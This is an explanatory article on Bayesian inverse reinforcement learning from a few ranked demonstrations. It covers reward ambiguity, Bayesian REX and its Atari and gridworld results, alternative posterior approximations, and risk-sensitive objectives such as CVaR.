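# Hedging against reward uncertainty when learning from a few ranked demonstrations

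## Why a few preferences leave the goal uncertain

In imitation learning, a robot or program learns a skill from examples of the task, without a hand-written objective. One family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, uses the examples to infer a reward function, a rule that scores situations as better or worse, and then searches for behaviour with a high score. More than one reward function usually fits the examples. With only a handful of examples, and a few judgements that one is better than another, very many fit, and they score new situations differently. A learner that hedges against this uncertainty keeps a probability distribution over the candidate reward functions and chooses behaviour that does acceptably under the unfavourable candidates as well as on average. The main algorithms that do this from ranked examples date from 2020 and 2021.

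### Three runs in a courtyard

A small wheeled robot has the job of clearing litter from a paved courtyard with flower beds along the walls. At every moment the robot is in some state, here its position and the locations of the litter, and it takes an action, such as rolling forward. It chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run. A demonstration is a trajectory that somebody records and shows to the learner, whether the run was good or bad. The reward function gives a number to each state (or to each state and action together), and the sum of these numbers along a trajectory is its return. A pairwise preference labels one of two demonstrations as better than the other.

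Suppose the caretaker steers the robot through three runs of ten steps and ranks them A over B over C, which yields three preferences. In run A the robot picks up three pieces of litter and stays on the paving for all ten steps. In run B it picks up two pieces and spends eight steps on the paving and two in the flower beds. In run C it picks up one piece, with six steps on the paving and four in the beds. The caretaker never writes down why A is best. The learner has to find a reward function under which A has the highest return and C the lowest, and all four of these qualify:

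| Reward function | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | What a robot does to maximise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per piece of litter | 3 | 2 | 1 | Collects litter, through the flower beds if need be |
| +1 per step on the paving | 10 | 8 | 6 | Parks on the paving |
| −1 per step in the beds | 0 | −2 | −4 | Keeps out of the beds and has no reason to do anything else |
| +1 per step on the paving, −1 per piece of litter | 7 | 6 | 5 | Stays on the paving and leaves the litter alone |

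The last row penalises the very thing the caretaker wants, and it still gets all three preferences right.

There are more than four candidates. Each preference requires one return to be higher than another, and a strict inequality like this still holds after any sufficiently small change in the weights. So if one such reward function fits a finite list of preferences, infinitely many do. Some of the extra candidates are harmless. For example, doubling every weight doubles every return but changes neither the ranking nor the best policy, and researchers often remove this freedom by fixing the overall size of the weights. The problem comes from reward functions that rank the three runs the same way but imply different choices for what the robot should do next.

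This problem predates learning from preferences. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which introduced the subject to machine learning, already characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) gave an example with four states in which the expert keeps returning to one of them. That state may be valuable, but the expert's action there also leads to each of two other states with probability 0.3, so the reward may just as well lie in either of those.

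Demonstrations without a ranking are consistent even with a reward function that is zero everywhere, since any behaviour is optimal under it. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that a single pair of demonstrations with unequal ranks rules this function out. A preference therefore carries information that an unranked demonstration lacks, but how much depends on the demonstrations. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, one error-free preference removes half of the possible directions for the weights, and in the courtyard all three preferences remove the same half.

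### Features that move together and features that never appear

The courtyard preferences all give the same information because litter, paving and flower beds change in fixed proportion. Between any two of the runs, each extra piece of litter comes with two extra steps on the paving and two fewer in the beds. The preferences show that this combination is worth having, but not how much each part contributes. A reward function with more weight on paving and less on litter can fit exactly as well. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, found the same trade-off with a simulated litter-collecting robot and three preferences. Among 20 reward functions from one run's posterior (the distribution over reward functions given the preferences), the weight on staying in the permitted area and the weight on picking up trash had a correlation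 of −0.46.

Suppose it rains and a puddle forms in the courtyard. None of the three runs includes a step through a puddle, so the puddle weight is multiplied by zero and the returns are the same whether that weight is −1,000 or +1,000. The preferences therefore provide no information about puddles, and the learner's estimate of the weight depends entirely on its prior assumptions. In another experiment, Javed and colleagues gave a simulated arm five preferences over demonstrations that never entered a certain region of the table. The inferred weights for that region ranged from −1 to +1, while the weight for reaching the target was strongly positive throughout.

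*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows most clearly that these are separate problems. Its learner starts from a reward function that a designer wrote by hand and treats it as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. The designer tunes the reward on Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass and target cells, and lava is added only afterwards. In one version, the robot has a separate indicator for lava, and the weight on that indicator has no effect on behaviour on the lava-free training map. In the other, the robot has two terrain sensors that always agree in training. On the test map, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass, and training doesn't settle which sensor the reward should depend on. In both versions, a robot that took the written reward literally often drove onto the lava, while one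 that inferred a distribution over rewards and planned cautiously mostly avoided it.

Lavaland is a small grid with convenient features, and all the methods did worse when the robot had to work from the output of a terrain classifier. The distinction still applies to preferences, and more labels on the same kind of demonstrations solve neither problem. A hundred more runs in which litter and paving rise together would not show how to divide the credit between them, and a hundred runs without puddles would not change the puddle weight.

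### What a learner can do about it

Behavioural cloning skips the reward function and copies the demonstrated actions. Small errors then lead the robot into states that no demonstration covers, where it has nothing to copy, and its performance still depends on the demonstrator's. Somebody also has to discard any poor demonstrations, which loses the information in the ranking.

A learner can also infer the one reward function that best fits the preferences (the maximum-likelihood, or MLE, reward) and optimise that. This can work very well. Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX), introduced by Brown and colleagues in 2019, often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration in video games and simulated locomotion. But they thought the large number of ranked pairs probably kept the reward from overfitting. Their locomotion tests used at least nine ranked demonstrations, which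 make at least 36 pairs. Three preferences constrain a reward function far less, and a learner that commits to one candidate has no record of the others it could have chosen. Picking the most probable reward under a posterior (the MAP reward) has the same weakness. Ramachandran and Amir also wrote that such posteriors typically have several peaks, so the highest peak represents the posterior less well than the average does.

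The third option is to maximize average return over the candidate rewards. For any fixed policy, the expected return is linear in the reward, so a policy's average return over all the candidates equals its return under the average candidate. Ramachandran and Amir used this to prove that the policy with the best average performance is the optimal policy for the mean reward. The learner can therefore plan with the mean reward alone. But as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observed, doing so discards the uncertainty found during inference. If the puddle weight is as likely to be +1 as −1, its mean is zero, and the robot drives through the puddle exactly as it would if it knew puddles were harmless. This is a problem for a user who would give up some average return to avoid a ruinous outcome, though not for one who cares only about average performance.

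At the other extreme, the learner can prepare for the worst reward function that fits. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, assumed that the true reward is a weighted average of known component rewards with no negative weights, and looked for the policy that maximizes its smallest advantage over the expert on any component. Copying the expert gives an advantage of zero on every component, so the best policy does at least as well as the expert, apart from errors in estimating the expert's performance. The learner can hope to do better only if it knows whether a higher score on each component is better or worse. If it doesn't know, Syed and colleagues suggested adding the negative of every component to the list. Any departure from the expert's score on a component then counts as a loss under either the component or its negative, so the policy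 chosen for the worst case can do no better than match the expert on all of them.

The more familiar complaint about worst-case planning is that it is too cautious. A robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain because it might be lava will also avoid a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) give the example of an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. They argue that the right amount of caution depends on the job. A car that detects a strange object in the road should slow down or change lanes, but much less is at stake when a vacuum cleaner encounters a strange floor pattern. Their objective therefore combines average performance with conditional value at risk (CVaR), which measures performance over an unfavourable share of the posterior, and a parameter sets the weight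 given to each.

### Bad luck and the wrong goal

Most older methods for cautious control address aleatoric risk, which comes from chance in the environment. For example, the courtyard robot's wheels might slip on wet leaves once in twenty runs, sending it into a flower bed. This risk would remain even if the caretaker had written out the reward function in full. Epistemic risk, by contrast, comes from not knowing the reward. Whether a puddle is harmless has the same answer on every run, but the learner lacks that information.

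A method that guards against aleatoric risk takes one reward function as given and uses the variation in returns between runs to choose policies that avoid very low returns. If the reward function is wrong, the method still optimizes for the wrong goal. For example, suppose a robot's inferred reward counts only the litter it collects. Making the robot averse to unlucky runs will make it collect litter more reliably, but if the most reliable supply is in the flower beds, it will regularly drive through the flowers to get it. More runs do not fix this, because chance variation averages out over many runs but the error in the reward function is present in every run.

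Javed and colleagues included one such method, Risk-Averse Imitation Learning (RAIL, 2018), in their litter-collecting test. RAIL penalises bad tails in the distribution of trajectories under a single learned reward, and it collected the least trash of the six algorithms. They attribute this to RAIL addressing only aleatoric risk. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because RAIL received only the better demonstration from each pair, and the algorithm it modifies, which has no aversion to risk, also did poorly. Javed and colleagues' own method averages each policy's return over randomness in the environment before it considers the bad cases among reward functions, so it offers no special protection against environmental hazards such as a slippery patch.

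### How the idea developed

Two lines of work, one probabilistic and one adversarial, began in 2007. Ramachandran and Amir replaced the single inferred reward with a probability distribution, arguing that a typical problem contains too little information to determine a single reward. They then used the distribution's mean to choose a policy. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treated learning from an expert as a game against an opponent who picks the reward. A linear program published in 2008 solved that game up to a hundred times faster.

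In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined the two lines of work by drawing samples from a distribution over rewards and planning for the worst of them. Like the 2007 method, theirs had to solve planning problems during inference, which limited it to small environments. T-REX avoided this in 2019 by learning from rankings, since checking a reward function against a ranking requires only the returns of the recorded demonstrations. However, it produced a single reward function without measuring its uncertainty.

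Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) supplied that measure in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Their algorithm, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), keeps the rankings but returns a posterior over reward functions, which they used mainly to bound how badly a finished policy might do. BROIL, the mixed objective of Brown and colleagues, appeared the same year and used such a posterior to choose the policy, but only in problems with a finite list of states and known dynamics. In 2021 Javed and colleagues extended it to continuous control with unknown dynamics as policy gradient BROIL (PG-BROIL). For their experiments with demonstrations, they took the posterior from Bayesian REX.

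## From ranked demonstrations to a distribution over rewards

Bayesian REX works in two stages. First, a neural network reduces each state to a short list of numbers, called features. Then a sampler draws many sets of weights on those features, favouring sets that explain the preferences well. The second stage is the same when a person writes the features by hand, as with the courtyard's litter, paving and flower beds.

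### How probable a preference is under a given reward

To update a probability distribution, the learner needs a likelihood: the probability of the labels it received if a particular reward function were the true one. Brown and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If demonstrations i and j have returns R(i) and R(j) under some reward hypothesis, the probability that the judge prefers j is

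exp(βR(j)) / (exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(j) − R(i)))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the returns. It is 0.5 when they are equal and approaches 1 as j's lead grows. The model describes a judge who rarely makes mistakes when the returns differ greatly but often guesses when they are close.

The inverse temperature β sets how reliable the learner assumes the labels are. At β = 0, every label has probability 1/2 under any reward function, so the posterior is the same as the prior. As β rises, contradicting a single label lowers a reward function's posterior probability more, and in the limit only the reward functions that fit every label have nonzero probability. Brown and colleagues set β to 1 for video games and to 50 for small grid problems.

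The learner multiplies the probabilities of the individual preferences to get the probability of the whole list, which need not include every pair. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), an earlier workshop version of the method, allows for a tie by entering the pair in both orders. The product of the two probabilities is then highest, at 0.25, for reward functions that give both demonstrations the same return.

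Multiplying the pairwise likelihoods assumes that the judge's errors are independent once the reward is fixed. This is doubtful when all the pairs come from one ranking. Twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 pairs, but eleven comparisons between neighbours are enough to determine the order. One misplaced demonstration can also make several labels wrong together. The posterior may then be narrower than the judge's knowledge warrants.

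Bayesian REX also restricts the reward to a weighted sum, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. The return of a trajectory is then w·Φ, where the feature counts Φ are the sum of φ(s) over all its states. A preference therefore affects the likelihood only through the difference in feature counts between the better demonstration and the worse one.

### Three preferences worked through

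The following example is constructed, and its numbers come from no experiment. A litter robot drives over a floor with a gray zone and a white zone. GRAY and WHITE count its steps in each zone, and TRASH counts the pieces it picks up. The robot receives three preferences, with these better-minus-worse differences in (GRAY, WHITE, TRASH):

1. (0, 0, 5): the better run has the same steps in each zone and five more pieces of trash.
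2. (−20, 20, 0): the better run has twenty steps on white where the other has them on gray.
3. (−10, 10, 3): the better run has ten steps on white in place of gray, and three more pieces of trash.

Let β = 1, and scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1. Under the weights (0, 0.5, 0.5), the better run leads by 2.5, 10 and 6.5 points. The formula turns these leads into probabilities of 0.924, 0.99995 and 0.998, and their product is about 0.92. The same calculation for other weights gives:

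| Weights (GRAY, WHITE, TRASH) | Preference 1 | Preference 2 | Preference 3 | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.924 | >0.999 | 0.998 | 0.92 |
| (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.924 | >0.999 | 0.998 | 0.92 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.500 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0.9, −0.1) | 0.378 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.38 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.924 | <0.001 | 0.029 | 0.000001 |

In all three differences, the GRAY entry is the negative of the WHITE entry, so the likelihood depends on only two numbers: the TRASH weight, and the WHITE weight minus the GRAY weight. Both numbers are 0.5 for (−0.5, 0, 0.5), (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (−0.25, 0.25, 0.5), so more preferences with this property could not separate these weights. They don't need to be separated if all runs have the same length and every step falls in one zone or the other, because the first two sets of weights then differ by a constant 0.5 per step and rank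 every policy alike. But if the robot can end a run early, (0, 0.5, 0.5) rewards it for each extra step on white, while (−0.5, 0, 0.5) does not.

The preferences almost rule out a reward that favours gray over white, because it gets a twenty-step difference the wrong way round. They provide much weaker evidence about trash. The weights (0, 1, 0) ignore trash, and their only penalty is that they give the first preference a probability of 0.5. If the first three rows of the table were the only candidates and equally probable beforehand, their posterior probabilities would be 39%, 39% and 21%. Even (0, 0.9, −0.1), which makes trash slightly undesirable, has a likelihood of 0.38.

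These figures depend on β. At β = 0.1 the likelihood of (0, 0.5, 0.5) falls to 0.27, while that of (0, 1, 0) is 0.32, so the reward that ignores trash now fits better. Both rewards score the better run higher in the second and third preferences, but the margin is larger under (0, 1, 0), and a larger margin adds more to the likelihood when labels are noisy. Three labels are too few to estimate β with any confidence, so the choice of β is a substantial assumption.

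### Drawing the samples

β and w enter the likelihood only as a product, so doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β. If some w fits every label, scaling it up keeps raising the likelihood. The scale of w must therefore be held fixed, and in the Atari experiments Brown and colleagues rescale w so that its squared entries add up to 1. This choice also affects how risky a policy looks, because it limits how large the policy's loss can be under each hypothesis.

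Brown and colleagues use a flat prior, except that it rules out any weights that give the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative return. They added this condition to get rewards that a reinforcement learning algorithm can optimise well, and they describe it as a shift in the range of returns that does not change the likelihood ratios. When the weights have a fixed size, however, the condition can also eliminate candidates. Suppose the lowest-ranked run in the example spent twenty steps on gray and collected nothing. Its return is −10 under (−0.5, 0, 0.5) and 0 under (0, 0.5, 0.5), so only the second is allowed, which rewards the robot for prolonging a run.

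The likelihood times the prior gives the posterior up to an unknown constant. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples without that constant by taking a random walk through the possible weights:

1. Start from random weights, rescaled to the fixed size.
2. Add a little Gaussian noise to every weight and rescale the result.
3. Divide the likelihood times the prior for these new weights by the same product for the current ones.
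4. Move to the new weights if this ratio is greater than a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise stay, and record the current weights again.

The walk always moves to proposed weights that fit better and sometimes to weights that fit worse. In the example, if the current weights were (0, 0.5, 0.5) and the proposal were (0, 1, 0), it would move with probability 0.50/0.92, or about 0.54. In the long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The actual steps were much smaller, with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.005 in four of the five Atari games and 0.05 in Seaquest. Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000, and kept every twentieth because neighbouring samples are nearly identical, which left about 9,750 reward hypotheses. If the walk never reaches some region with a high posterior probability, the samples understate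 the uncertainty about the reward, so Brown and colleagues list rapid mixing of the chain as an assumption behind their safety bounds.

As with T-REX, none of these steps involves planning. In Ramachandran and Amir's method, every proposal in the walk requires solving a new planning problem, because the likelihood compares each action the expert took with the alternatives, using the return each would lead to if the agent then behaved optimally.

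The linear reward makes sampling even faster. The learner passes each demonstration through the network once and stores its feature counts. With 12 demonstrations and 64 features, computing all the returns for a new proposal then takes 768 multiplications, regardless of the length of the demonstrations or the size of the network. Drawing 100,000 samples using 66 preference labels took about 5 minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics processor. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would need over 10 hours of training on a graphics processor for a single sample. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take more than a century, because each step of the walk depends on the one before.

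### Features learned from pixels

In an Atari game the learner sees only images, and nobody supplies features such as TRASH. Bayesian REX learns them before sampling begins. A convolutional network takes four successive grayscale frames and reduces them to 64 numbers, which serve as φ(s). One way to train the network is to predict the preferences with T-REX's ranking loss, but a network with many parameters can overfit a small set of rankings and miss features that matter to the true reward. Brown and colleagues therefore add four self-supervised tasks, whose correct answers come from the recordings themselves:

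- Inverse dynamics: predict which action the player took between two successive states. The features must then follow whatever the player controls.
- Forward dynamics: predict the features of the next state from the current features and the action, which requires information about short-term changes.
- Temporal distance: predict how many time steps separate two states from the same demonstration, which encourages features that measure progress.
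- Autoencoding: reconstruct the original frames from the 64 numbers, so that the features keep something of everything on the screen.

All the tasks except reconstruction use a single layer on top of the features. This encourages features that are useful in simple weighted sums, which is the only form the reward can take afterwards. In the racing game Enduro, some learned features rose when the player overtook a car, and others fell when a car overtook the player. These are the two events that change the game's score.

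The ranking loss was essential. With only the self-supervised tasks, agents scored zero in Enduro and below 200 in Beam Rider, where they scored more than 5,500 with all the losses combined. The self-supervised tasks helped less consistently. Adding them to the ranking loss raised the best score in three of the five games, though only narrowly in Enduro, and lowered it in Breakout and Space Invaders.

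After pre-training, the network is frozen and the sampler changes only the 64 weights of the last layer, so the posterior contains no uncertainty about the features. If the network has failed to encode something that matters, no reward hypothesis can give it any weight, and the spread of the samples does not reflect the omission. The posterior may also be too narrow because the same 12 ranked demonstrations are used twice, first to shape the features and then to infer the weights.

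### Atari results from 2020

Brown and colleagues tested the procedure on five Atari games in 2020. For each game, they took 12 demonstrations from successive stages of a partly trained agent and ranked them by the true game score, so the labels contained no human error. They hid the score and the number of lives from the learner. They then trained a new agent for 50 million frames on either the mean or the MAP reward and averaged its true score over 30 plays. They compared the results with the published scores of T-REX, which learned from the same demonstrations, and of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains an agent to match the demonstrator's distribution of states and actions. GAIL cannot use rankings, so it learned from 10 demonstrations about as good as the best of the 12.

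| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, MAP reward | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 | 3,335.7 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390.7 | 393.1 | 221.3 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 487.7 | 135.0 | 586.8 | 0.28 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 734.7 | 606.0 | 747.3 | 0.0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 | 1,032.5 | 370.2 |

Agents trained on the mean reward outscored the best demonstration in every game and T-REX in three of the five. These gains can't all be credited to the posterior, because Bayesian REX also had extra pre-training tasks and trained its agents on the raw predicted reward, whereas T-REX passed its reward through a sigmoid first. Still, the scores show that a linear reward on frozen features can compete with a reward network trained end to end, while also providing a posterior over rewards.

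The largest gap between the two Bayesian REX rewards is in Enduro, where the mean reward scored 487.7 and the MAP reward 135.0. The mean was also ahead in Seaquest and Space Invaders, while the differences in Beam Rider and Breakout were well within the variation between plays. The Enduro result is a good reason to average over this posterior instead of taking its peak, but it is weak evidence against single rewards in general, because T-REX optimises one maximum-likelihood reward and had the highest Enduro score of all. When Brown and colleagues trained the features with the ranking loss alone, the mean and MAP rewards both scored between 470 and 480 in Enduro, so the MAP reward's low score also depends on the features.

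Each of these agents maximised a single reward, so none of them hedged against reward uncertainty. Brown and colleagues used the full set of samples only to bound the performance of policies they had already trained.

### Against Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on small grids

A direct comparison with the older method is possible only where planning takes little computation. Brown and colleagues generated 100 random 6-by-6 grids with four binary features and computed each method's policy loss, the shortfall from the best possible return under the true reward. Both methods optimised their policies for the posterior mean reward. The suboptimal demonstrations were random walks ranked by true return.

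| Method and demonstrations | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, optimal | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Bayesian IRL, suboptimal | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked suboptimal | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The columns give the number of demonstrations, and IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning. With optimal demonstrations, standard Bayesian IRL does better than Bayesian REX. Bayesian REX has no ranking to learn from in that case, so the researchers added random walks labelled as worse, and its loss stopped improving at 0.034. With suboptimal demonstrations, Bayesian REX does much better, because standard Bayesian IRL treats a random walk as an attempt at optimal behaviour, and more demonstrations do not correct that error. A variant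 that learns from good and bad examples did better than standard Bayesian IRL, but its best loss, with 20 demonstrations, was still 0.843, against 0.006 for Bayesian REX.

The left side of the table matters most for a learner with only a few preferences. Two ranked demonstrations give one preference and a loss of 1.796. Five give ten preferences and a loss of 0.393, which is more than ten times the loss of Bayesian IRL with five optimal demonstrations. An optimal action carries information about all the alternatives the expert passed over, and Bayesian IRL extracts it by solving a planning problem. Bayesian REX skips planning and so loses that information. It needs about ten ranked demonstrations, or 45 pairs, to reach a similar loss, even with only four features and no labelling errors.

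### Ensembles, dropout and Gaussian approximations

MCMC on the last layer is one of several ways to represent uncertainty about a reward. Another is an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained on the same preferences from different random starts, with their disagreement used as the measure of uncertainty. A third is Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off some of a single network's weights during training and again at prediction time, so that its predictions vary. Brown and colleagues tried both alternatives, using an ensemble of five T-REX networks and 50 random dropout patterns on the last layer.

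Neither the ensemble nor dropout was reliable across all the games. The ensemble did well in Beam Rider and Space Invaders but scored 281.5 in Enduro and zero in Seaquest. Dropout had the best Beam Rider score of any method, 7,243.1, but scored only 52.6 in Breakout and zero in Seaquest. Dropout's lower bounds often failed to flag a policy that does nothing. A theoretical objection to dropout is that its spread need not shrink as data accumulates, whereas uncertainty about a fixed unknown should. The comparison somewhat favours Bayesian REX, because neither alternative used the self-supervised tasks. Ensembles have since become a common choice for the reward models of language models, where sampling all the weights is impractical.

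The Laplace approximation replaces the random walk with a single optimisation. It finds the most probable weights and centres a Gaussian on them, wide in directions where the posterior falls off slowly and narrow where it falls off fast. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the formula for the same logistic likelihood and a linear reward. Its prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, which keeps the weights from growing without limit, so they need no rescaling. In the three-preference example, the likelihood does not change when the GRAY and WHITE weights rise by the same amount, so the Gaussian's width in that direction would come entirely from the prior. The approximation suits evidence that bounds the weights from both sides. The example's evidence shows only that the WHITE weight is higher than the GRAY weight, not by how much, and a symmetric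 Gaussian represents this badly.

A Gaussian process drops the assumption of a linear reward. It is a distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) fits one to pairwise preferences, again using the Laplace approximation because the exact posterior is no longer a Gaussian process. The usual objection is the amount of computation, which Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, point out grows with the cube of the number of queries. Their own Gaussian process baseline ran out of memory after 650 queries on a ten-dimensional test function. The computation is trivial for three to five preferences, but so few comparisons constrain a flexible function less well than a linear one, especially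 in many dimensions.

Their alternative applies the Laplace approximation to the last layer of a trained neural reward model, which had about 512 parameters in their language-model test. Like Bayesian REX, it keeps the features fixed and models uncertainty only in the final weights, so its uncertainty estimates also fail to account for missing features.

### Reward posteriors in 2025 and 2026

Recent robotics research has largely kept the linear reward and the random walk. *APReL* (2021), a software library for learning rewards from preferences, describes linearity as a common assumption that keeps Bayesian learning tractable. *CRED* (2026) still assumes a linear reward, and samples the weights with an adaptive version of the random walk and a uniform prior. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) changes the data instead, asking for preferences between imagined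 lists of feature values sampled uniformly within their feasible ranges. Many of these lists describe runs that could never happen, but their features no longer rise and fall together as they did in the courtyard.

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) avoids the random walk by adding noise to the loss function for the MAP estimate, solving for the best fit, and treating the result as one approximate sample. Repeating this with fresh noise gives a set of samples. The procedure resembles training an ensemble, except that the noise is meant to imitate the spread of the posterior.

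Variational inference approximates the posterior instead of sampling from it. It picks a simple family of distributions and adjusts the parameters until the distribution is as close as possible to the posterior. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network that outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action. It uses the Bradley-Terry likelihood for preferences and separate likelihoods for demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops, then multiplies them all together. This scales to problems where a random walk would be slow, but it is less obviously suitable for hedging. Training draws noise separately for each transition, so one draw can make a puddle good at one step and bad at the next. Such errors partly cancel over a long run, but a cautious learner needs to prepare for errors that all point the same way, like those caused by a wrong weight in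 a linear reward.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, raise a related objection to the 2021 method on which MAVRL builds. The posterior variance comes out far too small because that method ties its rewards to a single estimate of each action's value. They did not test MAVRL, though it also keeps a single estimate of action values. Their method places a distribution on the optimal action values, including the correlations between them, and derives the rewards from it. This takes one step, because an action's reward is its optimal value minus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Going from rewards to optimal values requires planning, the bottleneck that led Brown and colleagues to switch to preferences. Bajgar and colleagues avoid it and report learning from raw pixels in two Atari games. However, they use unranked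 expert demonstrations, so their method is an alternative to Bayesian REX mainly where good demonstrations are available.

When labels are scarce, the prior may matter more than the choice of algorithm. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulated a robot arm that had ten demonstrations in which the teacher neglected one or two features. The standard approach carries the misleading evidence about those features into the preference stage. Their method first fits a Gaussian to samples from the demonstration posterior. It then makes the prior flat on the neglected features and concentrates it near zero on features that a language model classifies as irrelevant. Compared with the standard approach, this raised the reward of the robot's preferred trajectories by 13.0% after five preference queries and 11.3% after ten. The Gaussian alone did worse than the original posterior,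 so the gain came from correcting the prior. When the method misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence, and the robot did worse until enough preferences had replaced that evidence.

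## Objectives that give weight to the bad cases

Under each reward hypothesis, a fixed policy has one expected return, averaged over the randomness in the environment. Assigning each of these returns the posterior probability of its hypothesis gives a probability distribution over the policy's expected return. To compare policies, the learner needs a rule that reduces each policy's distribution to a single number.

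Javed and colleagues built a task, Pointmass, in which the distribution is short enough to work out by hand. A simulated point robot steers towards a goal, and a gray region lies on the direct route. The region could be grass that is easy to cross, or grass that hides mud and holes. The robot knows where the goal is, but it does not know the value b of each step in the gray region:

| b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
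|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

### From a distribution of returns to one number

Let X be the policy's return, treated as a random variable over the posterior. These are the main rules:

- The mean is E[X], the sum of the returns weighted by their probabilities.
- The worst case is the lowest return that has a non-zero probability.
- Value at risk (VaR) at level α is sup{x : P(X ≥ x) ≥ α}, the highest return that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least α.
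- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst 1 − α share of the posterior.
- Entropic risk is −(1/η) log E[exp(−ηX)], where a larger η means more caution. It approaches the mean as η goes to 0 and the worst case as η grows without limit.

For a single gray step they give very different answers:

| Rule | Value of one gray step | What makes no difference to it |
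|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | How far returns spread around the average |
| VaR, α = 0.95 | −40 | The size of the losses in the worst 5% |
| CVaR, α = 0.95 | −500 | Returns outside the worst 5% |
| CVaR, α = 0.90 | −270 | Returns outside the worst 10% |
| Entropic risk, η = 0.01 | −210 | Nothing, but η depends on the units of return |
| Worst case | −500 | The probabilities |

The VaR would still be −40 if the worst value were −5,000,000. Entropic risk uses every return, but the right η is hard to guess. At η = 0.001 the gray step is worth −3.2 instead of −210. Multiplying every return by ten has the same effect on the choice of policy as multiplying η by ten. Javed and colleagues used 0.001 in one task and 1 in another.

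The soft-robust objective, which Brown and colleagues introduced for imitation learning in 2020, combines two of these rules:

λ · E[X] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[X].

The level α determines how much of the posterior counts as the bad cases, and λ determines how much weight the average gets relative to them. At λ = 1 the learner maximises the mean, and at λ = 0 it maximises CVaR alone. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) uses a related method that samples N reward models and improves the policy's average performance on the k worst of them. The fraction k/N corresponds to 1 − α, and the method is risk-neutral when k = N.

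### Why VaR is hard to maximise and CVaR is not

VaR is useful for reporting how safe a finished policy is. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) treats it as a lower bound on the policy's return that holds with high confidence. Choosing the policy with the best VaR is much harder, because the learner must decide which hypotheses to ignore. With 100 equally probable hypotheses and α = 0.95, the policy can do arbitrarily badly under any five of them without lowering its VaR. Once those five are fixed, finding the best guaranteed return under the other 95 is an ordinary worst-case problem, but there are 75,287,520 ways to choose the five.

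Delage and Mannor proved in 2010 that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an exception from the same work, in which a Gaussian prior over rewards makes the problem convex, so standard solvers can handle it efficiently. This exception is of limited help here because posteriors from a few preferences are often lopsided rather than Gaussian.

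VaR can also hide risks that add up. Suppose a route crosses two patches, and each independently has a 4% chance of losing 500 and otherwise gains 10. At α = 0.95, each patch alone has a VaR of 10 because its bad outcome has a probability below 5%. But the chance that at least one patch is bad is 7.8%, so the VaR of the whole route is −490. *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and Zhou, 2016) notes that VaR is not a coherent risk measure, and this failure is the reason. CVaR is coherent, and it reflects the risk even for a single patch, where its value is −398.

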